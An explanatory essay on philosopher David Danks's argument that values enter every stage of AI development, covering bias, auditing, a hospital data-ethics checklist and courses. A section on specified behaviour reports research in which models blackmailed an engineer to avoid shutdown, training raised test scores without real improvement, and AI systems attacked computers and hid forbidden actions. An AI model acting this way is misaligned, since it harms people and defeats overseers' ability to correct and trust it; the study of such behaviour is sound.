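# David Danks on Building Ethics and Values into AI Design

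## Danks's early work on bias and design at Carnegie Mellon, 2016 to 2020

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems make choices about values at every stage, starting with which problem to solve. David Danks, a philosopher who also develops machine-learning algorithms, concludes that ethics is part of building such a system competently, and that an ethics board that first sees the system when it is nearly finished is involved too late. He told the technology news site GeekWire in 2018 that computer scientists often believe they are building something neutral and that values come in only when somebody uses it.

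Danks studied philosophy at Princeton and earned his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego, in 2001, with a dissertation on causal judgment. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Danks, 2024), he worked at Carnegie Mellon University from 2003 to 2021 and headed the philosophy department for the last seven years. He chaired the university's Institutional Review Board, which reviews research on human subjects, from 2009 to 2014, before he wrote about bias in algorithms. From 2019 he was also chief ethicist of the university's Block Center for Technology and Society. He returned to San Diego as a professor in July 2021 and moved in January 2026 to the University of Virginia, where he holds a chair in philosophy, AI and data science.

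Danks has sat on many advisory boards, including the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president on matters such as competitiveness, the state of AI science and the workforce. The U.S. Department of Commerce named him among the committee's first 27 members, and his three-year term began on 15 April 2022, according to UC San Diego (2022). A student reporter's article in The Cavalier Daily, *David Danks — professor of AI ethics and philosophy — arrives at the University* (2026), describes him as a current member of "a National AI Advisory Committee" concerned with mental health. Mental health was never the committee's remit, and his biography for the 2026 Tom Tom Festival refers to his membership in the past tense. The reporter may have confused the committee with the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, which works on mental health and is led by Brown University,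 with UC San Diego as a partner (Brown University, 2025). Brown's announcement does not mention Danks, so this is only a guess.

Much of Danks's technical work concerns causal discovery, which uses algorithms to infer cause and effect from data. In one project, which he described in UC San Diego's *AI Creeps Closer to Human Agency*, he and his colleagues use brain scans to find out how regions of the brain influence one another in people with schizophrenia. He told the foundation that funds his Virginia chair, in Jefferson Scholars Foundation's *Foundation-funded professorship brings leading AI ethics and philosophy scholar to UVA* (2025), that his curiosity about the human mind grew into curiosity about any mind, human or machine. This explains his interest in AI better than his interest in ethics. Richard Scheines, his dean at Carnegie Mellon, was more specific in Rea's *David Danks Wins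 2017 Andrew Carnegie Fellowship* (2017). He said Danks had taken up the ethics of electronic surveillance and cyberwarfare a few years earlier, which led him to the subject of trust. Danks's publications fit this account, with an article on automated responses in cyberwarfare in 2013 and one on mass surveillance in 2014.

By the end of 2016, Uber's self-driving vehicles were everywhere in the Pittsburgh neighbourhoods around Danks's home. In *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, Danks (2017) wrote that people would soon have to decide whether they could trust such machines. The $200,000 fellowship funded work on that question in vehicles, weapons, medicine and surveillance.

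### A value choice in an ordinary street

Danks also took his plainest example of a value in a design from the self-driving car. In the GeekWire interview he imagined a street with a limit of 25 miles per hour where the traffic moves at 45. The safest speed there is about 40, so the car cannot both obey the law and drive as safely as possible. Its planning software optimises a mathematical function, and whoever writes the function must put one aim above the other. "For it to go one block, you have had to solve this," he said. He was still using the example in 2026, when he told The Cavalier Daily that no engineer wants to inform the legal department that the company has designed a car to break the law.

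The decision about speed belongs to *problem specification*, in which developers decide what problem to solve, for whom, and what the system will predict or optimise. Danks places this stage at the start of a *development lifecycle* with six stages: identify, design, develop, deploy, use and refine. For the car, developers identify a need, such as safe travel through a city, design the planning function, develop the software with driving data, and deploy the car on particular streets. Passengers then use it, and engineers refine it based on what happens.

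An *after-the-fact review* is an ethical check made after developers have largely built the system and fixed its purpose and main design choices. At that point, a reviewer can notice that the car drives at 40 and ask for a cap on its speed. But she cannot easily reopen the question of what the car should optimise, because the engineers have already tuned and tested everything else around the original answer. This is the practical problem behind Danks's complaint to GeekWire about ethics as a "plug-in at the end".

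### The 2017 taxonomy of bias

A year before that interview, Danks and Alex John London, a colleague in Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department, had worked out what it means to call an algorithm biased. One case that prompted their work was software that predicts whether a convicted person will reoffend, which ProPublica journalists had accused of racial bias in 2016. In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) take the worry seriously but argue that several kinds of bias (statistical, ethical and legal) enter such software at different points, and that calling them all "bias" gives no guidance on what to do.

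Danks and London define bias neutrally, as deviation from a standard. An estimate that departs from the true value in a population has a statistical bias, and a judgment that departs from a moral norm has a moral bias. There are also legal, social and psychological biases. The same thing can therefore be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, they cite figures showing that women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions show a statistical bias because their share of women differs from that of the general population. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and how the present distribution came about, which can't be determined from the percentages alone. They acknowledge that the first figure is better grounds for suspicion, since there is a history of workplace discrimination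 against women and not against men.

They then name five sources of algorithmic bias, without claiming that the list is complete. The first is *training data*. If engineers train a self-driving car only in Pittsburgh but intend it for use across the United States, it will learn Pittsburgh's driving customs and apply them in places where customs differ. The same car may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh's traffic.

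*Algorithmic focus* concerns which information the algorithm uses. Suppose software that predicts job performance has access to each worker's gender. If it uses gender, it may breach a legal or moral standard even though its predictions are statistically sound. Ignoring gender makes its predictions deviate from the statistical standard if gender carries information about the outcome.

With *algorithmic processing* the bias lies in the computation, and engineers usually put it there on purpose. The expected squared error of an estimate is the square of its bias plus its variance, which measures how much the estimate jumps about from one sample to the next:

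expected squared error = bias² + variance

A method with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 therefore has an expected squared error of 5, lower than the 9 of an unbiased method with a variance of 9. Accepting some bias to reduce variance is common when samples are small, and it is the reason for many of the smoothing techniques in machine learning. Danks and London put ethical controls in the same category. Their example is an autonomous weapon with a module that stops it from firing at apparent enemy combatants near a UNESCO-protected site. The module is meant to make the weapon's decisions deviate from what they would otherwise have been.

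The last two sources of bias arise from how people use a finished system. *Transfer context* bias occurs when they use it outside the setting its developers intended. An American self-driving car would do badly in Britain, where people drive on the left. Less obviously, an algorithm from a research hospital might assume resources that a rural clinic lacks, and so allocate care wrongly. *Interpretation* bias occurs when the output means one thing and its user takes it to mean another. One example comes from Danks's causal research. A standard regression gives a non-zero coefficient to any variable that is statistically associated with the outcome once the other variables are held fixed, including effects of the outcome. A reader who takes the coefficients for causal strengths can get the direction of influence backwards. Another example is a monitoring system that scores people by "surveillance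 value", which could mean uncertainty about who they are, the probability that they are now doing something suspicious, or their resemblance to past offenders. If cameras are directed according to the wrong meaning, they will track the wrong people.

Danks and London admit that the line between transfer bias and training-data bias is thin. If the developers had meant their car for use worldwide, its failure in Britain would count as a fault in the training data rather than as misuse. The car behaves the same way in both cases. Only the intended use differs, and developers decide that when they specify the problem. On this account, nobody can say what kind of bias a system has without knowing what its makers meant it to do. Danks and London do not quite draw that conclusion. They write that bias can enter at every stage, but their list of stages begins with data sampling, and they treat the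 choice of problem only as a standard for judging the rest. Danks says more clearly in his interviews that choosing the problem is itself a decision about values.

### Why statistics cannot choose the response

Some biases do good. An algorithm that allocates healthcare helps shape the population it serves, so if it learns from current patterns, it may preserve existing injustices. Developers might therefore train it on data with the distribution they think is just. This would introduce a statistical bias to remove a moral one, which a rule against all bias would forbid.

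Before anyone repairs a bias, someone has to judge whether it is objectionable, all things considered. Danks and London take the case of a self-driving car that must distribute risk between its passengers and people outside. Some people think the car should minimise total casualties, others that it may give its passengers extra weight. Each camp will see the other's design as biased. If giving passengers priority were the only way to make people trust the cars, and the cars would greatly reduce deaths on the road, there might even be an obligation to build in the local bias. Danks and London offer no evidence that passenger priority is the only way to gain that trust.

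Where a bias does call for a response, they describe several. Developers can write a new algorithm or restrict where the system operates. Developers can also offset one bias with another, for instance by processing data to correct for a known sampling flaw. The people who use the output can also decline to base decisions on it alone.

Sometimes none of this is enough. In the example of gender and job performance, gender might correlate with a trait that an employer may fairly consider because it bears on the job, but that is hard to measure. Using gender as a proxy for that trait still seems to violate the norm against judging workers by gender, but omitting it discards relevant information. Danks and London decline to say whether the software may use it. A developer can use statistics to estimate how much accuracy is lost by omitting gender and which workers the errors affect. Someone must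 still decide how much accuracy to give up for the norm, and a developer who leaves gender in by default is also making that decision.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that the choice is unavoidable, not who should make it or how. Under the broad definition, "biased" also loses most of its force as an accusation, since it applies to both a weapon's safety module and a racially skewed prediction of reoffending. Danks and London accept this deliberately, because they consider a charge of bias "uninformative" until the accuser names the standard and the source and size of the deviation.

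### The engine and the hammer

In March 2019, Danks co-hosted a meeting at Carnegie Mellon of the Defense Innovation Board, which was drafting ethical principles for the American military's use of AI. At the time, he told Maderer (2019), in *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military*, that AI is not intrinsically good or bad. He described it as basically mathematics joined to some ideas about algorithms and compared it to an internal combustion engine, saying people should judge it by the ethical effects of what they might do with it. This is surprising after his earlier work, because it is close to the view he had questioned in front of GeekWire a year before.

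On an online panel in July 2020, covered in The Chautauquan Daily's *Carnegie Mellon University panel talks importance of ethical AI* (2020), Danks said that a hammer "embodies the value that everything is a nail". He added that most AI systems optimise for some task, such as predicting where a crime will occur or where an arrest might, and that somebody evaluates that task. Arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on where people commit crimes, so software that predicts arrests can send officers back to the neighbourhoods they already watch. Danks also warned that AI for crime prevention in the United States would most likely target communities of colour, and that developers cannot "slap some ethics on at the end".

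The dates suggest that he had not changed his mind in between. The paper with London came out in 2017 and the GeekWire interview in 2018, both before the engine remark. A month before that remark, at an event reported in Carnegie Mellon University's *Ethics should be integral to artificial intelligence development, says Carnegie Mellon expert* (2019), he said that supposedly objective algorithms "can be deeply biased". He also continued to emphasize use after the hammer remark. In April 2022, on DataStax's podcast *Deep Fakes, Responsible Data Science, and Trust with David Danks*, he said that the same code can bring great benefit or great harm depending on what people do with it. That year he also rejected the view that AI is "just math".

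In 2019 Danks was discussing what an army might do with AI, so applications were the natural place to start. But he also considered the ethics of development, telling Maderer that the university could influence how the military's technology is "developed and used". He worried most that a classification algorithm could mislabel a hospital and lead someone to order its bombing. The people who trained and tested that algorithm would share responsibility for the harm.

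The two comparisons also conflict less than they seem to. A tool can favour some purposes over others and still be neither good nor bad in itself, and a designer can think about potential applications before building anything. Only the phrase "basically mathematics" is hard to reconcile with this reading, because it excludes the maker's priorities. Danks did not explain the difference on either occasion, and the two texts support at most a shift of emphasis between a conversation about war and one about policing.

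## The argument for ethics at every stage of development, 2021 to 2022

In February 2022 Danks gave a talk against the view that AI is "just math", a phrase close to one he had used in 2019. In *Ethics in AI, Not Ethics of AI*, he describes the view as holding that AI is algorithms, algorithms are mathematics, and mathematics has no moral content. On this view, research and development would fall outside ethics.

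He grants part of this. Whether a series of steps proves a theorem does not depend on anyone's ethics. But mathematicians also choose which theorems to work on, and they prefer some proofs to others because they are simpler, explain more or generalise further. If mathematics were all that mattered, every valid proof would be equally good. His argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Ethics asks what people ought to value, and how they ought to act given their values.
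2. Every stage of an AI project requires developers to answer questions of this sort.
3. Developers therefore make ethical decisions throughout, whether or not they notice.
4. Making those decisions well is part of being skilled at AI, just as choosing a suitable learning method is.
5. Developers who make them badly have therefore done AI badly.

He supports the second step by going through the lifecycle. When developers identify a problem, they decide whose questions to answer, and they give up other projects to do it. In design they decide which constraints matter most, such as computing power, money or access to data, and colleagues may rank these differently. Development requires a standard for what counts as a good solution. At deployment, Danks thinks developers have a professional obligation to help others understand their results. During use they are obliged not to make misuse easy,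 although he concedes that nobody can prevent all of it and asks how developers would even hear of it. In *AI Ethics as Translational Ethics*, a lecture from that April, Danks adds that refinement raises the questions of which errors to fix and whose needs the system failed to meet.

Danks wants people to contrast AI with "unethically done AI". The usual contrast, with "ethical AI", makes ethical AI sound like a premium version. In a later keynote, reported in UC San Diego's *Creating AI That Helps, Not Harms*, he said that developers who respect human values "don't get a gold star", because they are only doing what they ought to do.

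The fourth step is the weakest. An unsuitable learning method makes a system fail at its task, but a system built on bad values, such as software for tracking dissidents, may perform its task very well. Danks needs an idea of skill closer to that of medicine, where a surgeon who operates flawlessly without the patient's consent has still practised badly. Doctors adopted that standard for their profession, and programmers could do the same. In the keynote Danks called for new social norms in computing, so his preferred contrast is best read as a proposal about what the profession should count as good work.

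### When every value counts as ethical

A different problem with the first step is that it defines ethics very broadly. In the February talk, Danks wrote that if something has value, it involves ethics. He added that "ethical" here refers to values and not necessarily to harm or benefit. By this definition, a preference for short proofs and a baker's preference for a darker crust are both ethical matters. The thesis that ethics runs through all of AI development then becomes true almost by definition, and the same is true of every other activity with a purpose.

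The weaker claim in Danks's talk is that developers choose between values at every stage. The stronger claim is that at every stage they make morally serious choices, which can harm people or treat them unjustly. His conclusion about "unethically done AI" depends on the stronger claim, because a poor choice between values is not always unethical. A mathematician who writes a clumsy proof, for example, has not committed misconduct. The stronger claim has to be supported with cases, since a definition cannot establish it, and Danks had worked through a good case the year before.

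### Predicting student success

In *Algorithmic bias* (2021), Sina Fazelpour, a philosopher at Northeastern University, and Danks follow one kind of software that universities use to predict "student success" through problem specification, data, modelling and deployment. They start with the choice of problem, whereas the 2017 taxonomy of bias had started with data.

They reject the "neutrality thesis", the belief Danks had described to GeekWire. Anyone who builds an algorithm treats the decisions it makes possible as important and has to choose what it should optimise, as with the self-driving car. Developers with different values can rarely agree on a single algorithm, the way politicians often can on a policy, because different values almost always lead to different functions to optimise.

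At the stage of *problem specification*, a university that wants to predict student success has to choose a measure of it, such as grades, the respect of fellow students or salary after graduation. Suppose it chooses first-year grades, and minority students face extra obstacles in their first year. If the university uses the predictions to award financial aid, those students may miss out on money they would have received if it had predicted second-year grades. But they may benefit if it uses the same code to decide who gets extra tutoring.

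The *data* can carry past injustice into the predictions, as Danks and London had warned, and they can also leave people out. A survey handed out at the counselling office will miss the needs of students who never go there, and no record shows how rejected applicants would have done at the university.

In *modelling*, developers decide which errors matter most, such as whether it is worse to tell a struggling student that she needs no help or to offer help to someone who would have managed alone. They can add a measure of fairness, but the common statistical measures conflict when groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. In an invented example, 50 of the 100 students in one group will drop out, and 20 of the 100 in another. In both groups the model identifies 80% of the future dropouts, and 80% of the students it flags do drop out. In the first group it flags 50 students, 10 of them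 wrongly, which is 20% of the 50 who would have stayed. In the second it flags 20, 4 of them wrongly, which is 5% of the 80 who would have stayed. The false alarm rate is four times as high in the first group even though the other two measures are equal, so someone has to decide which measure it matters most to equalize.

*Deployment* brings back the 2017 problems of transfer and interpretation and can also change how students behave. If only students below a certain average qualify for support, some have a reason to let their grades slip.

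Many of these choices affect who gets money, tutoring or a place, and they come up at every stage, so the strong claim is well supported for software that distributes help or opportunities. That support does not extend to all AI. A program that removes noise from telescope images also optimises something, but it is hard to say whom a poor choice would wrong, apart from people who might have benefited from a different project.

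### Risk or benefit: an illustration

Fazelpour and Danks also warn against using a prediction where a decision calls for knowledge of causes. Students who enrol in advanced classes may be more likely to succeed, but a university would be foolish to move everyone from remedial classes into advanced ones. The difference between predicting success and knowing what causes it matters even when all the predictions are right. In an invented example, a college can support 100 students and has two groups of 100 to choose from.

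| Group | Dropout risk without support | Dropout risk with support | Dropouts prevented by supporting 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 80% | 75% | 5 |
| Lower risk | 40% | 20% | 20 |

The college would prevent 5 dropouts if it ranked students by risk and supported the higher-risk group, but 20 if it ranked them by how much support would help and supported the lower-risk group. An accuracy audit would pass either model, because both predict correctly, one who will leave and the other what effect support will have.

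The right ranking depends on what the college wants. It might think that the students at greatest risk should get help first, or that it owes something to a group it has neglected. In either case, it should at least know that 15 more students will drop out. Most colleges that buy a risk model probably assume it will direct help where it does the most good, but here it would not.

A late reviewer could notice this if she asked what the predictions were for. She could not fix it by adjusting the model, because records of who dropped out do not show what difference support would have made. The college would need a trial of the support, or other evidence of its effects, and would have to plan for that before anyone built the software.

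### Translational ethics

Danks turned to remedies in the April lecture, which he gave online for TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. The lecture's announcement, *AI Ethics as Translational Ethics* (Danks, 2022), calls for an AI ethics that starts with the practices of design, development and deployment, then works out guidance for them. He thinks three existing approaches fail to do this.

The most common approach is to publish ethical principles. Danks objects that these have had little effect on practice and take no account of context. In his 2023 slides, *Data Policy as Translational Ethics*, he adds that principles describe finished systems rather than the process of making them, and contain no procedure for settling conflicts between them. For example, the college above could endorse both fairness and benefit and still not know whom to support.

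Other researchers try to build *ethical algorithms*, with moral reasoning in the code. Danks's counterexample is the CoBots, robots from Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon. They have no explicit calculus for moral dilemmas and "just" look for a low-cost path through their surroundings. The lesson is presumably that the costs reflect values, though Danks does not say this in his slides. Whoever sets the costs can decide, for example, how much room a robot leaves for a person in its way.

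The last approach is to *specify behaviours* that a system must show. According to Danks, this takes an implausible amount of detail and works only in a "closed world" where designers can foresee every situation. It also neglects differences in values between groups and is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

His alternative takes its name from translational medicine, the research that carries findings from the laboratory into the clinic. *Translational ethics* is research that turns ethical theory into practices developers can use. It has four kinds of remedy:

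- *People* need interdisciplinary education and training in collaboration. In the keynote Danks guessed that perhaps 1,000 people in the world could build a trustworthy AI system for any purpose, and he wanted 100,000.
- *Processes* include datasheets, which document the data, and model cards, which document the model. He also lists ethical triage, and audits both before and after deployment.
- *Policies* cover regulation, industry standards and incentives. His 2023 examples are rules on when to start a data project at all and on how people and algorithms should work together.
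- *Partnerships* would bring specialists together to connect values to code and to let organisations with different principles share systems.

Danks's inclusion of triage suggests that he does not expect every project to need the same scrutiny, which fits the weak claim better than the strong one. His complaint about principles also applies to several of these remedies. The college can learn from a model card that its software ranks students by risk, but not whether risk is the right basis for ranking them. Researchers in translational medicine can check whether patients recover, but there is no equally accepted test of whether a practice has made a system more ethical.

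Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, thinks that critics of principles expect too much of them. His 2025 draft, *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, compares principles to a constitution, because people weigh them against one another and each community has to work out its own standards from them. The two positions are therefore closer than Danks's slides imply, since working out standards from general commitments is much of what Danks wants translational ethics to do.

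### Specified behaviour and ethical reasoning

Research on language models has since tested his objection to specified behaviours. In *Ethical and methodological challenges in building morally informed AI systems*, Hagendorff and Danks (2023) examined models trained on large collections of people's moral judgments. They gave one of these, Delphi, 152 prompts describing immoral conduct, based on a psychological questionnaire about how people excuse their own behaviour. Delphi was fairly resistant to euphemisms and victim-blaming, but it accepted almost every prompt that presented wrongdoing as a means to a higher end or shifted responsibility to someone else.

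The samples were small, and Delphi was a far weaker model than those of 2026. Hagendorff and Danks also make an argument that does not depend on Delphi. A developer who trains software to detect cancer can check its answers with independent tests, but there is no agreed way to check which moral judgments are correct. Developers must therefore decide which judgments to train on, and the model keeps the norms of that time while society's norms change.

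Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more direct evidence in May 2026. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests using fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something unethical to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

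These results support Danks's objection. The model still failed often, even though the researchers had specified the right behaviour in situations very like the test. They also found that such training could improve the test score without improving behaviour in separate audits, which is the danger Goodhart's law describes. Reasoning may not account for all of the drop to 3%, because the instructions used to generate the better answers also stressed transparency and deference to human decisions.

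A different set of examples, in which a user faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, worked better still. About 3 million tokens (fragments of words) of these conversations had the same effect as 28 times as much data resembling the test, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of the values the company wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

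The same research complicates Danks's claim in the February talk that principles "almost never imply tangible actions". When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving admirably, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution never mentions the test scenarios. Danks was talking about human developers with a list of principles, whereas these models had millions of words of explanation and worked cases. That is arguably closer to translation than to a bare list, but it still started from principles.

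It also gives great influence to whoever writes the principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' values before teaching them how to behave. Two models with identical training in behaviour could end up with different values, depending on the specification.

By December the outlook was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. In the May experiments, teaching a model reasons worked better than teaching it behaviour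 alone, but Lindsey's account suggests that neither is reliable outside the situations developers think to test.

### Who checks the developers

If ethics is part of a developer's skill, developers will often be judging their own work, and they may be the wrong people to do it. They face deadlines and answer to employers, and most have no training in ethics. Fazelpour and Danks argue that the standard approach to fairness in machine learning depends on value judgments that its technical methods cannot justify. Ratti cites them for the claim that developers adopt off-the-shelf ethics tools uncritically.

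He considers the charge partly misplaced. He thinks some ethicists should work out which commitments a society should hold its AI systems to, and others should build those commitments into the systems. He calls only the second job "ethics in AI", a much narrower use of the phrase than Danks's. On this view, a programmer who applies a fairness measure does not also have to defend it.

This would work if programmers received the commitments in enough detail. "Treat both groups fairly" leaves open whether a programmer should equalise false alarms or the reliability of the flags, and as the figures above show, she may not be able to do both. She needs only enough ethical training to recognise such a choice and refer it to someone with the authority to make it.

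Danks has also argued for outside checks on developers. With 19 co-authors, he proposed them in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021), which warns that developers may be "unintentionally blind" to risks. The paper calls for a risk assessment before a system goes into service, an audit trail like an aircraft's flight recorder, and adherence to the rules of each place and industry. Its model is financial auditing, in which outsiders inspect a company's accounts and investors mostly trust the result.

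Such audits are compatible with ethics throughout development, but they would not necessarily catch the college's mistake. Falco and colleagues discuss only safety and leave social justice aside. They also want pass-or-fail rules, which make audits easier to enforce but invite the problem with fixed targets that Danks raised a year later when he objected to specified behaviours. An assessment before a system goes into service may still come after its developers have decided its purpose. To help the college, an auditor would have to examine the problem specification and ask whether the software should predict risk or benefit.

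The idea still has support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for independent experts with access to non-public information to verify the safety and security claims of the companies building the most advanced models. An auditor with that access could check a company's account of its early choices, if the company had recorded them.

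## Courses and a hospital checklist as tests of the argument, 2018 to 2025

Between 2018 and 2025, Danks tried two ways of getting people to examine the values in their own technical work. He designed a checklist for the data staff of a children's hospital, and he taught courses for students who would later build AI systems.

Staff at Seattle Children's Hospital had noticed the problem themselves. Douglas Diekema, a physician and bioethicist there, described their worries in *Unanticipated Ethical Issues Arise When Data Are Collected and Analyzed* (2021). Data specialists sometimes felt that seeing patients' private records in their work was a breach of confidence. Some suspected that an analysis a colleague wanted would be biased, or that someone would use patient data for marketing. Others had to supply performance figures without knowing what managers would do with them.

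One of Diekema's examples is the number of patients a clinician sees per hour. Seeing more patients brings in more revenue, but patients who need an interpreter take longer. Suppose a visit takes 20 minutes without an interpreter and 30 minutes with one (invented numbers). A doctor whose patients never need an interpreter sees three an hour. A colleague who needs one for half her patients averages 25 minutes a visit and sees 2.4 an hour, so her score is 20% lower even though she works just as fast. If her pay depends on the score, she has a reason to skip the interpreter.

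An analyst can calculate this figure correctly and still contribute to the harm, because the mistake is in the choice of what to measure, which is part of problem specification. The analyst may well notice the mistake, but someone else usually decides what to measure.

### Eight questions without a pass mark

The data staff formed a working group and wrote a checklist with Danks and Diekema. They published it in November 2020 with an article, *The case for information fiduciaries*, which argues that hospitals need fiduciaries for patients' data. A fiduciary has the power and the duty to act for another person, as a trustee does.

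The checklist was for the hospital's data engineers, analysts and statisticians, who could apply it to any data project, including databases and dashboards as well as predictive models. Two of its developers, Dwight Barry and T. Eugene Day, wrote in International Statistical Institute's *Hey Facebook… don’t tell her we told you she’s pregnant!* (2021) that staff should consider ethics from the outset and throughout development. The eight questions come in pairs:

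- *Privacy.* Patients rarely know that a hospital can combine data from several sources and infer things they never disclosed. Staff consider whether such inferences could be a problem.
- *Bias and equity.* Staff consider whether the analysis would be biased, for instance through the way the hospital collected the data, and lead to unequal outcomes.
- *Transparency and measurement.* Patients may have a moral right to know why somebody made a decision about them, and staff should be able to work out how a model produced its output.
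- *Overall issues.* The last pair covers the project as a whole.

Staff answer each question on a sliding scale, and no score stops a project. Barry, the hospital's principal data scientist, explained this choice in *Data Ethics Checklist*, a reply to readers written after November 2023. He and his colleagues found existing checklists too long for daily use and thought a pass-or-fail form would cut discussion short. They wanted data staff and clinicians to talk through the arguments for and against a project. An analyst could mark a serious equity concern about the patients-per-hour figure and take it to the clinic's manager, but the checklist would not require the manager to change the measure.

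The readers, who belonged to a British discussion group called the Data Ethics Club, saw other weaknesses. According to Woodgate's *Data Ethics Checklist at Seattle Children's Hospital*, they could not tell what the scores meant or what anyone was supposed to do with them. They also thought the last two questions came close to asking people whether they were good and trustworthy, which most people would like to answer yes to.

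It is much easier for someone else to check a factual answer than to check whether a colleague has placed her own concern at the right point on a scale. In the University of Rochester Medical Center's *DIRECT Digital Ethics Checklist* (2025), the possible answers are "yes", "no" and "unclear". A second person could check the answers to items such as whether staff record a tool's outputs and review them regularly, or whether the tool predicts stigmatised conditions such as substance abuse.

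A form with a threshold can still allow discussion. Some members of the Data Ethics Club had used forms that developers had to complete before a project could proceed. Woodgate writes that these forms left room for explanation and that a team helped people fill them in. The hospital could have had both a conversation and the power to stop a project.

O'Reilly's *Of Oaths and Checklists* draws on *The Checklist Manifesto*, a 2009 book by the surgeon Atul Gawande. Everyone in an operating theatre already knows that surgeons must scrub before operating, so a surgical checklist guards against lapses in an accepted practice. The Seattle checklist had to do more, because some of its users did not believe there was anything to check.

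### What became of the checklist

In February 2021, Barry and Day were optimistic. They concluded from an internal questionnaire that the checklist had prompted staff to think about ethical issues they would otherwise have left implicit or ignored.

Barry's later account is much more negative. Soon after the checklist came into use, an anonymous survey went to the hospital's roughly 120 data professionals. Several replied that they saw no use for the checklist and did not expect to use it in their daily work. This may be the same questionnaire that Barry and Day had described favourably. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a checklist can help some people but not others. Barry does not say how many people replied or how many "several" was, so readers cannot calculate what share of the staff rejected it.

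The hospital also held workshops that combined checklist training with discussion of ethical issues in data. Attendance was voluntary, and most attendees were already convinced that such issues were widespread. As staff left and enthusiasm faded, Barry saw the checklist used less and less. By the time he wrote, he knew of no one, himself included, who had used it recently. He had hoped for a panacea and called the result "something of a failure", but added that the checklist had worked quite well where it started a conversation between data staff and clinicians.

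He explains why some staff resisted. Most accepted that patient privacy and studies of health disparities raised ethical questions, but some were surprised to hear the same about database design, and not all of them believed it. They found the arguments academic and opaque, or hard to follow if English was not their first language.

These doubts match the gap in Danks's own argument between the claim that every stage involves values and the claim that every stage involves morally serious choices. An engineer can agree that she prefers one database layout to another without seeing why anyone should call that ethics. A case might have persuaded her, such as a patient record with a single language field that lists a child as an English speaker, so that nobody books an interpreter for the child's mother. Diekema's preferred form of training, in which an ethicist would meet data staff every month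 or quarter to discuss examples from their own work, would produce such cases.

The Data Ethics Club wanted scenarios too, and technical questions such as whether enough data are missing to bias the results. Barry replied that missing data are an ethical problem but have decent technical solutions, and that including them would distract from the open-ended issues. Leaving out the technical questions kept the checklist short, but they were the ones closest to the analysts' expertise, and without them the rest may have seemed remote from their jobs. The omission is odd for a tool that Danks designed, since he argues that ethical choices are part of technical work.

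### Does the failure count against Danks?

The evidence is thin because it concerns one hospital, has no comparison group, and comes mostly from one author's recollection. Nobody reports having measured whether the checklist improved the hospital's data products. Use of the checklist may have declined as much because its champions left as because of its design. Still, Barry's later account deserves more weight than the optimistic one of 2021, because he had several more years of experience and no obvious reason to understate his own project's success.

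The hospital also seems to have tried only part of what the article recommended. Data Ethics Club (2023) lists the article's five recommendations: ethics training for all data personnel, a standard ethical review during the development of every new product, a review of older products when staff upgrade or revise them, guidance for staff on each project, and hospital data ethics committees that could refer difficult cases to an Institutional Review Board or a bioethics team. Barry describes optional workshops and a checklist that people could ignore, and he does not mention a committee.

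The tool that failed was voluntary and had little backing. That fits translational ethics, in which such tools are only one of four kinds of remedy. In the keynote that UC San Diego reported, Danks described the governance of AI as a spectrum from peer pressure to regulation. Seattle relied on peer pressure, and the people who felt it were mostly those who already agreed.

This only partly defends his argument. If ethics is part of doing data work well, skilled data workers should welcome help with it, as they welcome a tool that finds bugs, but several saw no use for it. Danks could reply that the profession has not yet adopted the standard he proposes, and that professions seldom adopt standards by leaving each member to choose. But then someone has to require ethics in computing, because it cannot spread just by developers coming to see that it improves their work.

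Barry reached a similar conclusion. He now favours formal policies, such as an ethical review of every machine-learning model that the hospital puts into production, and his department was working on such rules when he wrote. But a review that begins when a model is ready for production comes after the fact, a weakness Danks has criticised since 2018. A rule limited to machine-learning models would also not cover the patients-per-hour figure, which can be calculated without machine learning.

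Compulsory review can start earlier. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2025) has published a checklist for the initial planning of health AI. Developers answer detailed yes-or-no questions, first to review their own work and then to report to independent reviewers. The first of its five areas is usefulness, usability and efficacy, which is not a heading in the Seattle checklist. A hospital could refuse to fund a project until somebody outside the team had read the answers. This would combine the compulsory review Barry wants with the early timing Danks wants, though the checklist alone does not compel anyone to do this.

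Barry also wants to develop the idea of the fiduciary. Hospitals give data staff access to extremely sensitive records on the assumption that the staff will use them to support patient care, and he wants to make that assumption explicit. Some members of the Data Ethics Club strongly agreed, but the group pointed out that it is often harder to say who owns data than who owns money. An explicit duty to patients would at least give an analyst grounds to object to a harmful measure, though she would still need protection from the manager who asked for it.

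### The courses

Danks has pursued training longer than any other remedy. In the autumn of 2018 he began teaching AI, Society and Humanity to undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon, and a year later more than 90 students enrolled, according to the university's *New Minor Aims to Shift Thinking About Advancing Technologies*. The course became one of two core courses in Societal and Human Impacts of Future Technologies, a new minor that Danks had begun to develop two years before. The minor was open to undergraduates in every subject. Its students also took courses in technology, in social and behavioural science, and in ethics, policy and design, and finished with a project.

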